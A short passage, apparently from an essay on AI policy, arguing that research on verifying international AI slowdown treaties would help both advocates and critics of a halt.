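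That uncertainty makes research on verification worthwhile for both camps. Hendrycks and colleagues call treaties toothless partly because nobody can check them, so better methods would weaken one of the main objections to a slowdown. If the methods kept failing, advocates of a halt would have good reason to stop relying on a treaty and work more on security and defence.
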